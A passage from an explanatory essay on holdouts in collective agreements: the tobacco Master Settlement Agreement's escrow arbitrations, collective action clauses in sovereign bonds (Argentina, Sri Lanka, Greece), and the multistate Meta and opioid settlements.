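In the last row, the failing states do not receive enough money to cover the full cut, so the companies lose the remainder.

For the ten jurisdictions, staying out became more attractive as others joined. The MSA reverses this, because a state that neglects its escrow statute faces a greater risk to its payment as other states improve their enforcement. Even if every other state were lax, a state would still do better to enforce its statute, provided that enforcement cost less than 16.8% of its payment. If courts strike down the model statute despite the state's full defence of it, the MSA limits the state's loss to 65% of its payment.

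### The refund loophole

Even so, non-participating manufacturers (NPMs) grew quickly. Tobacco Law Blog's *Arbitration Panel Rules Against State of New Mexico* (2013) reports the independent auditor's finding that about 8% of the market moved from signatories to NPMs between 1997 and 2003. If the 8% is in percentage points, it implies a cut of about 18% in the signatories' payments to the states.

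One cause was a clause in the model statute that capped what an NPM had to leave on deposit. The cap was the amount the state would have received if the maker had joined the MSA, and each state receives only a small fraction of a signatory's national payment. Suppose a maker sold all its cigarettes in a state with a 2% share of the settlement money and deposited $1 million there. As a signatory, it would have paid roughly $1 million, of which the state would have received $20,000, so it could ask for the other $980,000 back. A maker that sold equally across the country would get much less of its money back, so the clause rewarded makers that concentrated their sales in one or two states.

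The NPM Adjustment Arbitration Panel explains that a non-participating manufacturer (NPM) could sell in a state for up to 15 months before its first deposit was due, then move to another state without paying. Many NPMs were foreign companies that states struggled to identify, serve with legal papers or collect from.

The states, in consultation with the companies, drafted two changes to state law. One removed the refund clause. The other, known as complementary legislation, created a directory of approved brands, so that a state could remove a manufacturer that had not paid and act against shops and wholesalers that still sold its cigarettes. Most states had adopted both by 2005. A directory is a much stronger tool than a lawsuit because the state can enforce it against businesses within its jurisdiction, without having to find a factory owner abroad.

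The statute covers only packs that the state has taxed and stamped, so it does not cover smuggled cigarettes. Tobacco Law Blog's *Arbitration Panel Rules in Favor of New York State* (2013) describes a ruling that New York did not have to collect escrow on tribal sales.

### Deciding in 2013 who had enforced in 2003

The companies and states resolved their disputes about the years 1999 to 2002. They took the 2003 dispute to arbitration before three retired federal judges, as the MSA requires. According to Tobacco Law Blog (2013), the case began in 2010, when 17 companies sought credits from 52 states and territories. Three companies and 15 states were still in the case when the judges ruled in September 2013.

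Nine states passed: Colorado, Illinois, Iowa, Maine, New York, North Dakota, Ohio, Oregon and Washington. Six failed: Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Pennsylvania. The rating agency Moody's estimated that those six would lose a combined $500 million or so, 50 to 60% of their payments for 2014. Passing was worth a lot even to a small state. The Maine Attorney General's *Maine prevails in nearly $50M case with Cigarette Manufacturers* (2013) announced that Maine would keep $44 million it had already received and get about $5 million more.

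The losing states complained, fairly, that the MSA never defines diligent enforcement. WFYI (2013), an Indianapolis broadcaster, reported the Indiana attorney general's objection that the judges had invented a standard and applied it to decade-old conduct. The state also complained that the judges had faulted it for paying for enforcement from other funds instead of its settlement money. A spokesman for the companies replied in IBJ, a business newspaper, that the losing states could have avoided the result by enforcing their statutes or by accepting a settlement the previous December.

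That reply does not answer the point about the standard. A state official in 2003 could not have known how many inspections or lawsuits would be enough, and later judges did not make it much clearer. The 2003 panel's definition required a "significant attempt" to meet the statute's requirements. The panels for 2004 decided that no concise definition was possible, and the panel for 2005 to 2007 agreed. The latter panel listed nine factors it would consider, such as data checks, staffing and the effect on the market, and said it might consider others.

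Still, the main items on these lists were fairly predictable. All the panels looked at whether a state knew who was selling, whether it collected the deposits and what it did when a maker failed to pay. A fixed target, such as deposits on 95% of NPM sales, would have been easier to apply, but it would have given states a reason to undercount the sales. The companies had also added to the confusion by assuring states that failing to pass complementary legislation would not count against them, then arguing that diligence included enforcing that legislation.

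### The 2012 settlement and the states that refused it

In late 2012, during the arbitration over payments for 2003, the companies offered the states a deal. States that accepted gave up the chance to prove that they had enforced their laws on companies outside the settlement, but took a much smaller cut in their payments than if they had lost. They also got disputed money that the companies had paid into a separate account. IBJ reported that these states received more than $1 billion in net additional cash and protection from further cuts for 2003 to 2012.

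JAMS's *Stipulated Partial Settlement and Award*, which put the deal into effect in March 2013, covered 19 states and territories. Others joined later, including Kentucky, which settled in June 2014 after its defeat. Altria says that 39 had joined by December 2025 and that Philip Morris USA alone has received $1.47 billion under the settlement since 2014. New York and Montana made separate deals.

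The states that refused worried about who would bear the settled states' part of the cut. The cut is divided among states that failed to enforce their statutes, and nobody had ruled on whether the settled states had enforced theirs. Suppose states with half of all payments settle, states with 40% prove they enforced, and states with 10% fail to prove it. The cut is again 16.8% of all payments. If the settled states count as having failed, the cut is spread over 60% of the payments, and each failing state loses 28% of its payment. If the settled states count as having enforced, the whole cut falls on the states with the last 10%, which lose their entire payments.

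*State v. Philip Morris Inc*, Midpage's summary of Maryland's court case, describes how the 2003 panel chose an approach in between. The panel reduced the total cut in proportion to the settled states' share and left the rest to the states that had not settled. In the example, half the cut would remain, and the failing states would lose 84%. This made refusing the deal risky, because the companies could offer generous terms to most states while the refusers faced three times the loss they would have had if the settled states had counted as failures.

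Several of the states that refused went to court. Missouri asked for its own arbitration, but the trial court denied the request and let the finding against the state stand, as the Missouri Court of Appeals recounted in *State of Missouri v. American Tobacco Co* (2015). The trial court did change how the panel had divided the payment cut. Missouri defended that change in its *SC95422 State second brief* (2016) to the state's Supreme Court, arguing that the MSA required a decision on every state before anyone divided the cut.

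The argument resumed over 2004 sales. In 2017, the new panels presumed that settled states had failed to enforce but let the companies try to prove otherwise. As a result, cigarette companies praised a state's enforcement while the state itself insisted that it had been lax. In 2022, the panels withdrew that rule and decided that, in sharing the cut, a settled state always counts as having failed to enforce.

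In January 2026, the New Mexico Court of Appeals upheld the 2022 rule in *State ex rel. Torrez v. American Tobacco Company*. The court reasoned that only a state can prove its own diligence and that nothing obliges it to try. On this reading, a state that refuses to settle is better off when other states accept, because they absorb part of a cut that might have fallen on it. States kept joining the settlement anyway, probably because it offered quick money and an end to their legal bills.

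### Still arguing about 2004 to 2007

In the same decision, the New Mexico court restored the arbitrators' finding that the state had failed to enforce in 2004. The arbitrators had heard the evidence in 2022, 18 years after the sales. They found that fewer than half of the NPMs operating in the state had deposited anything in escrow in 2003 and 2004, and that only 38% of NPM sales in 2003 led to proper deposits. The state said deposits were missing for just 1.7% of NPM sales in 2004. The court did not decide which figure was right, because judges may not overturn an arbitration for a mistake of fact.

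New Mexico also argued that the arbitrators had punished it for misusing its complementary legislation, a type of law the MSA does not require. The court agreed that a state could be diligent without such a law. But New Mexico had based nearly its whole defence on that law, so the arbitrators were entitled to examine how well the state had used it.

Ten states arbitrated over 2004. Missouri, New Mexico and Washington failed, though Washington had passed for 2003. *National Arbitration Panel Once Again Backs Iowa Tobacco Payment Dispute* (River Cities' Reader, 2021) reports that Iowa won again and that the panel praised it for continuing to improve its methods. Altria says Philip Morris USA received about $52 million for 2004.

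Maryland, which had failed for 2003, passed for 2005, 2006 and 2007. The NPM Adjustment Arbitration Panel found that the state had removed 14 NPMs from its directory over those three years, leaving six by the end of 2007. NPMs held 0.63% of the state's cigarette market in 2004 and 0.30% in 2007. In 2007, deposits covered all the NPM sales on which they were due. The companies' experts pointed out that Maryland never audited the sales reports it relied on, but the state's totals closely matched the companies' own data.

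The market figures are good evidence that a state can keep NPMs out, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole, since a maker barred from Maryland could still try to sell in other states. Some of Maryland's work also seems to have produced little except a good record. The state filed 12 lawsuits against NPMs and won judgments in 11, but it rarely collected any money. An expert for the state counted sales covered by those judgments as successful enforcement, which helped produce an enforcement rate of 99.9% for 2005.

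The panel ruled on Maryland in November 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Wisconsin to Receive $24 Million After Arbitration Win* announced another victory for a state, but other states settled. In 2024, under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts NPM Adjustment Settlement Agreement*, the companies took a credit worth 46% of the disputed $211 million for 2005 to 2011. The near-even split suggests that neither side was confident, although Massachusetts also avoided the risk of bearing other states' shares of the cut. The two sides still have to arbitrate over 2012 to 2016, then 2017 and later years.

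Washington State made two deals covering the years up to 2015. Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal* describes a $277 million settlement with R.J. Reynolds and other companies in April 2025 and a later settlement with Philip Morris for about $66 million. Philip Morris had stayed out of the first settlement, and the companies disagreed over it. Mealey's' *Court Compels Tobacco Company Arbitration Of $277M State Settlement* (2025) reports that in September a judge sent their claims against Philip Morris to arbitration as well. In April 2026, Altria said the companies were still arbitrating with six states over the years 2005 to 2007.

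### Did the threat work, and at whose expense?

Even with such long delays, the prospect of a penalty was apparently enough to make a state act, at least if the state took it seriously. Maryland set up its directory in 2003 and 2004 and hired more staff in 2007, years before the 2013 ruling that it had failed in 2003. The delays ought to weaken the incentive, because a governor who cuts the enforcement budget today will be long out of office when the state loses money for it. New Mexico's officials also knew of the obligation, but the arbitrators concluded that they had too few resources and too little organisation to meet it.

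The national results are mixed. Every state passed the escrow statute, and dozens of companies joined the MSA. But the signatories' loss of market share exceeded the two-point allowance in each year from 2005 to 2007, and the Massachusetts agreement refers to disputes for every year up to 2023. NPMs' market share never fell back to the roughly 0.4% they held before the settlement. They might have taken far more of the market without the statutes, but there is no state without one to compare.

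A broader objection is that the MSA makes states depend on cigarette sales. The payments they receive fall when the signatories sell less, and fall further if smokers switch to NPMs. A state that has already budgeted the money has some reason to want Philip Morris to keep its customers. But states had a similar interest before 1998 because they taxed cigarettes, and the settlement payments discourage smoking by raising the price of every pack. From 2004, the founders also owe a further $300 million a year, before adjustments, for anti-smoking education if the signatories' market share reaches 99.05%.

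Critics also see the MSA as a cartel that state governments protect. The founders could raise prices to cover their payments with less fear of cheap competition, because the states would make competitors set money aside. New makers have never had the exempt share that small rivals got for signing early, and 38 cents a pack is a heavy burden for a firm whose only advantage is price. In defence of the arrangement, the founders also pay on all their sales, and an NPM that set nothing aside for smokers' medical bills would be selling cheaply partly at the public's expense. The deposits also remain the NPM's property unless a state establishes a claim, and the oldest, made in April 2000, reached their 25-year limit in April 2025.

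## How do collective action clauses bind creditors who refuse a debt deal?

The tobacco settlement made it expensive for companies to stay out, but it could not force them to sign. Many government bonds contain a stronger term, the collective action clause (CAC), which lets a large majority of bondholders accept new payment terms on behalf of everyone, including those who voted against them.

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. A government usually issues many series of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. When it can't pay, it offers to swap them for new bonds that repay a smaller sum, pay less interest or fall due later. The new bonds are worth less than the old ones, and creditors call the loss a haircut.

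### Why a country cannot go bankrupt

A bankruptcy court can reduce a failed company's debts and bind every creditor to its decision, but no court can do this for a country. *The International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution* (Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Grund, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt to change this, a procedure like bankruptcy centred on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in crisis. Anne Krueger, then a senior IMF official, proposed it in 2001. Politics and concerns about sovereignty stopped it, and the IMF's members have since promoted better debt contracts instead.

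Creditors can sue a government that has borrowed commercially, at least in New York and England, whose laws govern most international bonds. But collecting the money is difficult. Creditors generally can't seize embassies, military equipment or central bank reserves, and most of a government's other property is in its own country.

Suppose a country owes ten creditors $10 million each and can afford to pay only $60 million. If all ten accept a 40% cut, each gets $6 million. If one insists on full payment and gets it, the other nine share $50 million, or about $5.6 million each. The holdout gains $4 million, and each of the others loses less than half a million, so they may put up with it. But if five hold out and are paid in full, the other five get only $2 million each. Few creditors will accept a cut if they expect so many others to refuse.

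People in the defaulting country suffer while creditors wait for one another. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues cite research showing that poverty increases shortly after a default and that life expectancy declines over the following decade. On average, it takes 7.9 years to reach a restructuring that keeps the country out of default for at least two years.

### Argentina's fifteen-year dispute

Argentina defaulted at the end of 2001. Its New York bonds required every holder's consent to change the payment terms, so it could only invite creditors to swap their bonds for new ones. About three-quarters accepted its offer in 2005, taking a loss of roughly two-thirds. A second exchange in 2010 brought the total to about 93%.

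NML Capital, an affiliate of the American hedge fund Elliott Management, refused both offers. It had bought bonds cheaply and wanted their full value. It won judgments in New York but could not collect on them. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal later ordered the ship's release.

NML then found a more effective legal argument in the bonds themselves, which contained a *pari passu* clause promising to treat them equally with Argentina's other debts. Judge Thomas Griesa ruled that Argentina had broken this promise by paying creditors who had accepted the exchanges while paying NML nothing. He ordered that whenever Argentina paid those creditors everything then due to them, it also had to pay NML everything due to it. Argentina therefore couldn't pay the other creditors one instalment of interest without paying NML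 its whole debt plus years of interest. The order also covered the banks that passed on the payments, so Argentina could not ignore it.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014, and Argentina defaulted again the next month. Creditors who had accepted a large loss years earlier went unpaid because others had refused to do so. In 2016, a new Argentine government agreed to settle with NML and three other funds for about $4.65 billion, roughly 75% of their claims.

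The dispute changed bond contracts in two stages. The lawyer Francis Beaufort Palmer devised CACs for English-law bonds in 1879 to stop an unreasonable minority from causing deadlock, but they were still rare in New York-law bonds before the 2001 default. After the default, a group of rich countries drafted a version for New York bonds. In 2013, during the NML case, the US Treasury convened a working group to design stronger clauses, which the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published in 2014. According to the IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025), bonds now generally combine these with a revised equal-treatment clause. The new wording makes clear that a government need not pay holdouts in proportion to what it pays everyone else.

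### Three ways to count the votes

The 2014 clauses let a government choose among three voting rules. Votes count by the amount of debt that each creditor holds.

| Rule | Approval needed across all series | Approval needed within each series |
|---|---|---|
| Series by series | None | 75% |
| Two-limb | 66⅔% | 50% |
| Single-limb | 75% | None |

These figures are from the IMF, but Farah-Yacoub and colleagues give 66⅔% for the first rule. The single-limb rule also requires the government to offer all the bondholders the same new bond or the same choice of bonds. Without this condition, holders of the largest series could vote themselves good terms at the expense of holders of smaller series.

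A series-by-series vote is the easiest to block. With a 75% threshold, anyone holding just over a quarter of a series can stop a change to it. Sri Lanka faced this problem after it stopped paying its foreign debts in April 2022. Hamilton Reserve Bank, a small Caribbean bank, claimed about $250 million of a $1 billion series due that July. Bloomberg Law's *Sri Lanka Sued by Bondholder in US After Historic Default* (2022) reported that the bank held more than 25% of the series, which would probably let it block a change.

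Sri Lanka had $12.55 billion of international bonds to restructure, of which Hamilton's holding was only 2%. If all the bonds had allowed pooled voting, Hamilton would have needed far more:

- **Two-limb rule:** about $500 million to keep the 2022 series out, or just over $4.18 billion to defeat the overall vote.
- **Single-limb rule:** just over $3.14 billion, more than three times the size of the entire 2022 series.

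Hamilton could still have protected itself under the two-limb rule by doubling its stake, but under the single-limb rule even buying every bond in the series would not have been enough.

Sri Lanka pooled seven series of bonds and held separate votes on four others. In late 2024, holders of more than 96% of the pooled bonds accepted its offer, as did 96 to 99% in three of the separate votes. In the fourth, on the 2022 series, acceptance fell short of 75%. Verité Research (2025), a Sri Lankan think tank that designed one of the new bonds, puts the amount left unexchanged at $273 million. If all of that was in the 2022 series, about 73% of its holders by value took the deal. They could still swap their own bonds, but their votes did not bind Hamilton.

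### Hamilton in court

Hamilton acted before the vote. According to the National Law Review, it demanded immediate payment in May 2022 and asked Sri Lanka to exclude its series from the payment freeze. In June it sued in New York for full payment and for an order like NML's, which would require Sri Lanka to pay Hamilton a proportionate amount whenever it paid other foreign creditors. Cleary Gottlieb, which had represented Argentina against NML, pointed out in *Creditor Files SDNY Lawsuit Against Sri Lanka* that New York courts had rejected such arguments in many earlier cases.

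Judge Denise Cote granted a six-month pause in the case in November 2023, with the US government's support, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Stays Debt Litigation Against Sri Lanka at U.S. Request*. Britain and France also backed a pause. Cote extended it four times, until the end of January 2025, by which time Sri Lanka had completed the exchange. The pause kept Hamilton from disrupting the talks, but it was at the judge's discretion, and another court might have refused it.

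The two sides have since argued about whether Hamilton really owns the bonds. In April 2025, according to the Sri Lankan newspaper The Morning, the judge let Sri Lanka investigate who the beneficial owner was, and the answer could lead her to dismiss the case. In March 2026, she allowed further expert evidence on the question. The last written argument was due on 29 July 2026 (Fernando, 2026, *Order issued in favour of SL in HRB dispute*), more than four years after Hamilton sued.

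The rest of Sri Lanka's restructuring went ahead without Hamilton. Daily FT's *Govt. briefs bondholders, says 94% of debt restructured* reported in August 2026 that the country had agreed terms with just under 99% of its external creditors. Hamilton may still get paid in full, but unlike NML, it has not held up a whole country's debt.

### Making refusal less attractive

Before CACs were common, governments could use exit consents to discourage holdouts without binding them. Under many New York bonds, changing the payment terms required unanimity, but a simple majority could change other terms. Creditors who accepted a swap would vote, as they left, to weaken the old bonds. They might end the bonds' stock exchange listing or remove terms that helped a holder to sue. Holdouts were then left with bonds that were harder to sell and enforce. Ecuador used this method in 2000.

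An exit consent is therefore an outsider penalty, and a majority can abuse it. In 2012, a London court struck down one that Anglo Irish Bank had used. Creditors who took its offer had voted to let the bank buy out everyone else for one cent per €1,000 of debt. The judge held that a majority could not use its power to coerce the minority in this way.

A minimum participation condition reassures creditors who accept a swap that they won't give up money for a deal that leaves the country insolvent. Ukraine set its minimum at 67% in 2024, and Sri Lanka set its at 90%. Hamilton's 2% was too small to make Sri Lanka's swap miss that minimum, which would have required refusals from holders of more than $1.25 billion in bonds. A very high minimum may not be credible, as with the ten jurisdictions.

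Creditors who accept also worry that someone else will get more later. A most-favoured-creditor clause requires the country to top up their payments if it gives a holdout better terms. In the example of the ten creditors, suppose nine have accepted $6 million each and the country later pays the tenth $10 million. It would then owe the nine another $4 million each, or $36 million in total, which gives it a strong reason to refuse to pay the holdout in full.

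The clause can also prevent a sensible settlement. Argentina's 2005 bonds contained one that lasted until the end of 2014, and the government gave it as a reason for not settling with NML that summer. Sri Lanka's new bonds exempt payments required by a final court judgment, so the country doesn't have to choose between disobeying a court and paying billions more to everyone else. But Hamilton could therefore win full payment in court without triggering a top-up, whereas a negotiated settlement for the same amount would trigger one. *Sri Lanka Engages in Talks to Restructure Remaining 2022 Bonds* (News On AIR, August 2025) reported that other holders of the 2022 series were discussing terms in line with the earlier exchange.

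Some recent deals also let creditors reinstate part of the debt they gave up. If Sri Lanka defaults again in certain circumstances, creditors can add about $3.03 billion back to the amount it owes, nearly all of the $3.05 billion they gave up. The IMF says this can make a cut easier to accept when another may follow. Government lenders usually postpone repayment instead of reducing the amount owed, so without this term private creditors would enter a second round of talks with smaller claims. The drawback is that the country loses its debt relief just when it is in trouble again.

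### Greece changes the rules afterwards

In 2012, Greece went further than any of these. Most of its bonds were under Greek law, so its parliament could change them, and it passed a law that let two-thirds of the voting creditors, counted across all the Greek-law bonds together, bind the rest. *Restructuring sovereign bonds* (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, 2020) found that this produced full participation across 75 government bonds.

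Parliament could not change Greece's foreign-law bonds in the same way. Each of those with CACs required a separate vote, and more than half of these votes fell short of the threshold. Holders kept €6.4 billion of bonds out of the deal, and Greece kept paying them in full. Creditors therefore fared very differently depending on which law covered their bonds and how the votes were counted.

The Greek-law creditors had bought bonds without a clause that let others outvote them. Greece could impose such a rule afterwards only because it both owed the debt and made the law that governed the bonds. Some small investors complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the state had violated their property rights, and lost in 2016. Even so, an investor may reasonably see a difference between accepting a voting rule when buying a bond and learning of one after the borrower has run out of money.

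### Do the clauses reduce holdouts?

Fang and colleagues examined 418 bonds in 23 restructurings between 1994 and 2015. The share of creditors who held out ranged from none to all across bonds. Bonds with haircuts 25 percentage points larger had holdout rates about 9 points higher, after allowing for other differences. Holdout rates depended on how a bond's haircut compared with others in the same deal, and the overall size of the debt relief predicted them poorly.

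Creditors may therefore care about being treated worse than other creditors, like the players in Amsterdam who disliked contributing when someone else did not. But self-interest could also explain the pattern. A creditor who swaps a bond that is about to fall due for one that matures in ten years takes a large loss, while one who refuses can soon demand the full sum in court. Hamilton's bonds were due only weeks after it sued. Small series also attracted more holdouts, which would make sense if investors wanted a blocking stake they could afford.

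Bonds with collective action clauses (CACs) ended up with holdout rates 10 to 20 percentage points lower than bonds without them. Most of the difference appeared only after the votes took effect. Before that, holders of bonds with CACs were only slightly more willing to accept the deal, and that difference could have been chance. In this sample, then, the clauses seem to have worked mainly by binding creditors who had refused. They made a clear difference only for haircuts of about 30% or more.

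Fang and colleagues then simulated how each voting rule would have worked in Argentina in 2005, Uruguay in 2003 and Greece in 2012. Only the single-limb rule would have ensured full participation, especially for bonds with large haircuts. But a simulation based on past votes cannot show how investors would have behaved under a different rule. Some might have voted no to press for a better offer for everyone if holding out no longer gave them a chance of full payment.

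Recent restructurings have gone better than the simulation might suggest. The IMF reviewed five bond restructurings that used CACs, in Suriname, Ghana, Zambia, Ukraine and Sri Lanka. Apart from Sri Lanka's 2022 series, the lowest approval in any vote was 92.1%, for one of Zambia's three series. Only one creditor, Hamilton, sued during a restructuring. None of the five countries used the single-limb rule, nor did Ecuador or Argentina in their 2020 restructurings. One likely reason is that the rule requires governments to make everyone the same offer, and they often want to treat some series differently from others.

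Approval was above 90% in each deal, so the clauses had to bind only a few creditors. Some creditors probably voted yes because they knew refusing would gain them nothing, but large investors who had helped negotiate the terms may simply have found them acceptable. The IMF also attributes the shortage of lawsuits partly to the difficulty of collecting money from a government, which is unrelated to voting rules. Five deals are too few to separate these explanations.

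Pooling can be abused because the government chooses which series to count together. A rule that stops a minority from blocking a deal therefore also needs some protection against a debtor that chooses the pool to get a majority. In 2020, Argentina wanted to be able to drop series from the pool after seeing the votes, so that an overall majority could still bind those that remained. Creditors objected that this was gerrymandering, and Argentina accepted limits.

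### Why restructurings still take so long

The IMF found that the eight restructurings it reviewed took an average of 2.5 years, compared with 1.1 years for the 13 in its previous review, although one might expect faster deals if the clauses work. Restructuring Sri Lanka's bonds took 983 days.

Restructurings have slowed partly because more countries now default before they negotiate, and such cases take longer. This cannot be the only reason, because restructurings after a default also slowed, from an average of 1.7 years to 2.8. The IMF also points to the pandemic, more complicated bonds and the practice of settling with lending governments before private creditors. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues note that observers largely blamed Zambia's delays on disagreements among lending governments, which a CAC cannot resolve because it binds only bondholders.

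Pitchford and Wright (2010), in *Holdouts in Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, raise a more direct objection, that collective rules may themselves cause delay. The rules stop creditors from free riding on the losses others accept. But negotiating with a government is expensive, and if every creditor will get the same terms in the end, each has a reason to let others pay for the lawyers and do the bargaining. In their calibrated model, collective rules reduce delay by more than 60% when restructuring is simple and cheap, but double it when restructuring is complicated and costly.

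Recent restructurings have been complicated, so the longer delays fit the theory, but there is less evidence of the behaviour it predicts. The IMF reports that bondholders formed committees promptly, even in Ghana and Sri Lanka, where they split into two groups. Large funds have enough at stake to do the work, and debtor governments often pay the committees' advisers. Loans without such clauses have taken even longer to restructure than bonds. The evidence therefore supports the IMF's explanation more strongly, though a comparison of a few countries cannot rule out some delay of the kind Pitchford and Wright describe.

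### Creditors who never agreed

A bank loan to a government usually requires every lender's consent to change the payment terms. An expert group convened by the British government produced model clauses in 2022 that would let 75% of the lenders in a loan bind the rest, but market participants told the IMF that nobody had adopted them. Lenders are reluctant to give up a veto, and no major borrower or bank has set an example by adopting the clauses. In September 2025, Ghana, Sri Lanka, Suriname and Zambia were all still negotiating over commercial loans, some time after completing their bond exchanges. Many loans also have only one lender, so a voting clause would have no effect. A lender with collateral has little reason to negotiate.

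Legislators in New York have proposed to bind such creditors by law. One bill would create a procedure for restructuring government debt, and another would limit what creditors can recover. A third would revive a defence against people who buy debt to sue over it, and would lower the state's 9% statutory interest rate. At that rate, a $250 million claim grows by $22.5 million a year during the dispute. Neither these bills nor a British bill to cap recoveries had passed by the IMF's review in autumn 2025. Britain, Belgium and France already have narrower laws, but nobody had used them by then.

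Creditors responded before any of the New York bills became law. Sri Lanka's new bonds let holders of 20% of a series request a move to English law and courts, subject to a vote, and Suriname's new bonds made a similar change easier. The IMF found no general shift away from New York, but the reaction shows how quickly investors will look for a way to leave if someone else proposes to change their rights.

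Investors have been much more willing to accept limits that they can see before they buy. Between June 2020 and June 2025, about 98% of new international government bonds by value included the stronger collective action clauses. Research cited by the IMF found that investors did not demand higher interest in return. When investors buy a bond, they do not know whether they will later be in the majority or the minority, and those who dislike the clause can buy something else. The majority's power over a holdout like NML or Hamilton comes from the holdout's agreement to the clause when it bought the bond. A government that has never joined an AI treaty has given no such consent, so other governments cannot bind it by outvoting it.

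Advance consent also spreads slowly, because it applies only to new contracts. The stronger clauses covered about half of outstanding international bonds in June 2020 and 79% five years later. Roughly half of the bonds that still lacked them will mature after 2035.

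## What happens when some US states stay out of a joint lawsuit or settlement?

US states are nearly as free as countries to refuse one another. A multistate action is an investigation, lawsuit or settlement that several state attorneys general pursue jointly. Any attorney general can decline to join or drop out before the end, and the other 49 cannot overrule that decision.

A few state attorney general offices usually do most of the work of demanding documents, questioning witnesses, sharing what they find with the other states and negotiating the terms. Every state then has some weeks to accept or refuse. A state that accepts gives up its claims under its own laws, often in a judgment from its own court. A state that does nothing keeps its claims, unlike people in many class actions, whom a court can bind even if they did nothing.

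The case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed this pattern almost to the end. The Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) reports that nearly every attorney general in the country began cooperating in 2021 to investigate how social media companies treat children. According to PBS, eight states led the investigation of Meta: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont. A group of 33 states sued in a single federal case in 2023, and others sued separately. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial, 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories settled, but Florida refused, even though it had helped lead the investigation.

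### What Meta paid inside and outside the deal

Florida, New Mexico and Texas stayed out of the joint settlement with Meta. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote that the "payouts are peanuts" compared with the harm, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. New Mexico had already taken Meta to trial alone, and Texas announced its own settlement on the same day as the joint one.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says Meta will pay the group between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. Klibanoff (2026) reports that Texas will get just over $1 billion. The New Mexico Department of Justice puts the total that Meta must pay there at $942 million. These sums are easier to compare after dividing by population:

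| Who | Amount | Per resident, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Joint settlement, guaranteed | $12.2 billion | $42 |
| Joint settlement, maximum | $17.1 billion | $60 |
| Texas | just over $1 billion | $32 |
| New Mexico, before appeal | $942 million | $440 |

Texas has more than 31 million people, so its billion-dollar settlement is less per resident than the average the group is guaranteed. Its teenagers also get much the same protections, including a two-hour daily limit. On these figures, Texas gained nothing by settling alone.

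New Mexico has done far better so far, but Meta plans to appeal. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March, and a judge added $567 million in August. At the group's average rate, the state's guaranteed share of the joint deal would have been about $90 million, so going alone was worthwhile if the state had more than about a one-in-ten chance of keeping the full award. The state's attorney general told reporters that the appeal could take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026), a public radio station in Albuquerque.

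Payments per resident varied widely among the states that joined. Stateline's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that the payments follow population, but the state-by-state amounts published by Becker's Behavioral Health do not fit that pattern. Vermont will get at least $143 per resident, New Hampshire about $112 and Tennessee about $72, while Georgia will get less than $10. Vermont, New Hampshire and Tennessee had all sued Meta in their own courts in 2023. They may have received more because settling meant giving up their own trials, although Vermont and Tennessee had also helped to lead the investigation. A state can therefore sue alone and still settle with the group. Some states that had never sued also received money.

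States outside the deal may benefit from the changes to Meta's products but cannot enforce them. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), only the participating governments can go to court over a violation, and an independent auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general. If Meta relaxed the limits in Florida, which is outside the deal, the state would need to win its own case.

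Meta also wanted its competitors to take part. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), about $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok each paying a similar amount and adopting three of the same measures. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one and lasts ten years instead of five.

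The states therefore have billions of dollars to gain by pursuing Meta's rivals, much as the tobacco settlement gave them a reason to pursue cigarette makers that had not signed. According to Calvert, some critics call the arrangement "regulatory capture via litigation", and it would certainly reduce any disadvantage to Meta from restricting its own users. But teenagers who reach Instagram's time limit can open TikTok, so the states have their own reason to want the same rule on every platform.

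### Opioids: more money if your cities sign

In July 2021, the three largest American drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, offered to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to end lawsuits over their part in the opioid epidemic. The states had sued, and so had thousands of cities and counties. A deal with the states alone would have left the companies fighting in court for years, so they tied the payments to local participation.

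A state that joined was sure of only 55% of its maximum share. It could earn another 40% if its local governments gave up their claims, either because the state passed a law ending local lawsuits or because every local government that had sued, and the larger ones that had not, signed the settlement. Partial success earned part of that 40%. The last 5% depended on later local lawsuits not getting far. A state with a maximum share of $200 million would get $110 million if no local government signed, and up to $90 million more if they all did.

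This gave each governor and attorney general a strong reason to deal with holdouts that the companies could not easily reach. It also put pressure on the cities, because a city that refused could cost its neighbours money for treatment.

The distributors could also withdraw if they thought too few governments had joined. They reviewed participation twice, once after the states had signed and again after the local governments had. By February 2022, 46 of the 49 eligible states had accepted (West Virginia had settled with the distributors earlier), as had local governments representing more than 98% of the population covered by local lawsuits, and the companies went ahead with the settlement.

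Alabama, Oklahoma and Washington stayed out of the national deal with the distributors. Washington took the companies to trial in November 2021 and settled in May 2022 for $518 million. The attorney general's office said this was $46 million (roughly 10%) more than the state would have received from the national deal, but Washington had risked losing a long trial to get it. Huntington and Cabell County, in West Virginia, lost their own trial against the same three companies in July 2022, and an appeals court did not revive the case until October 2025.

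### Purdue Pharma: objectors who raised the price for others

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, but its owners, members of the Sackler family, did not. They had taken about $11 billion out of the company and offered to return some of it if the bankruptcy court would protect them from all further opioid lawsuits, including lawsuits by people who rejected the deal.

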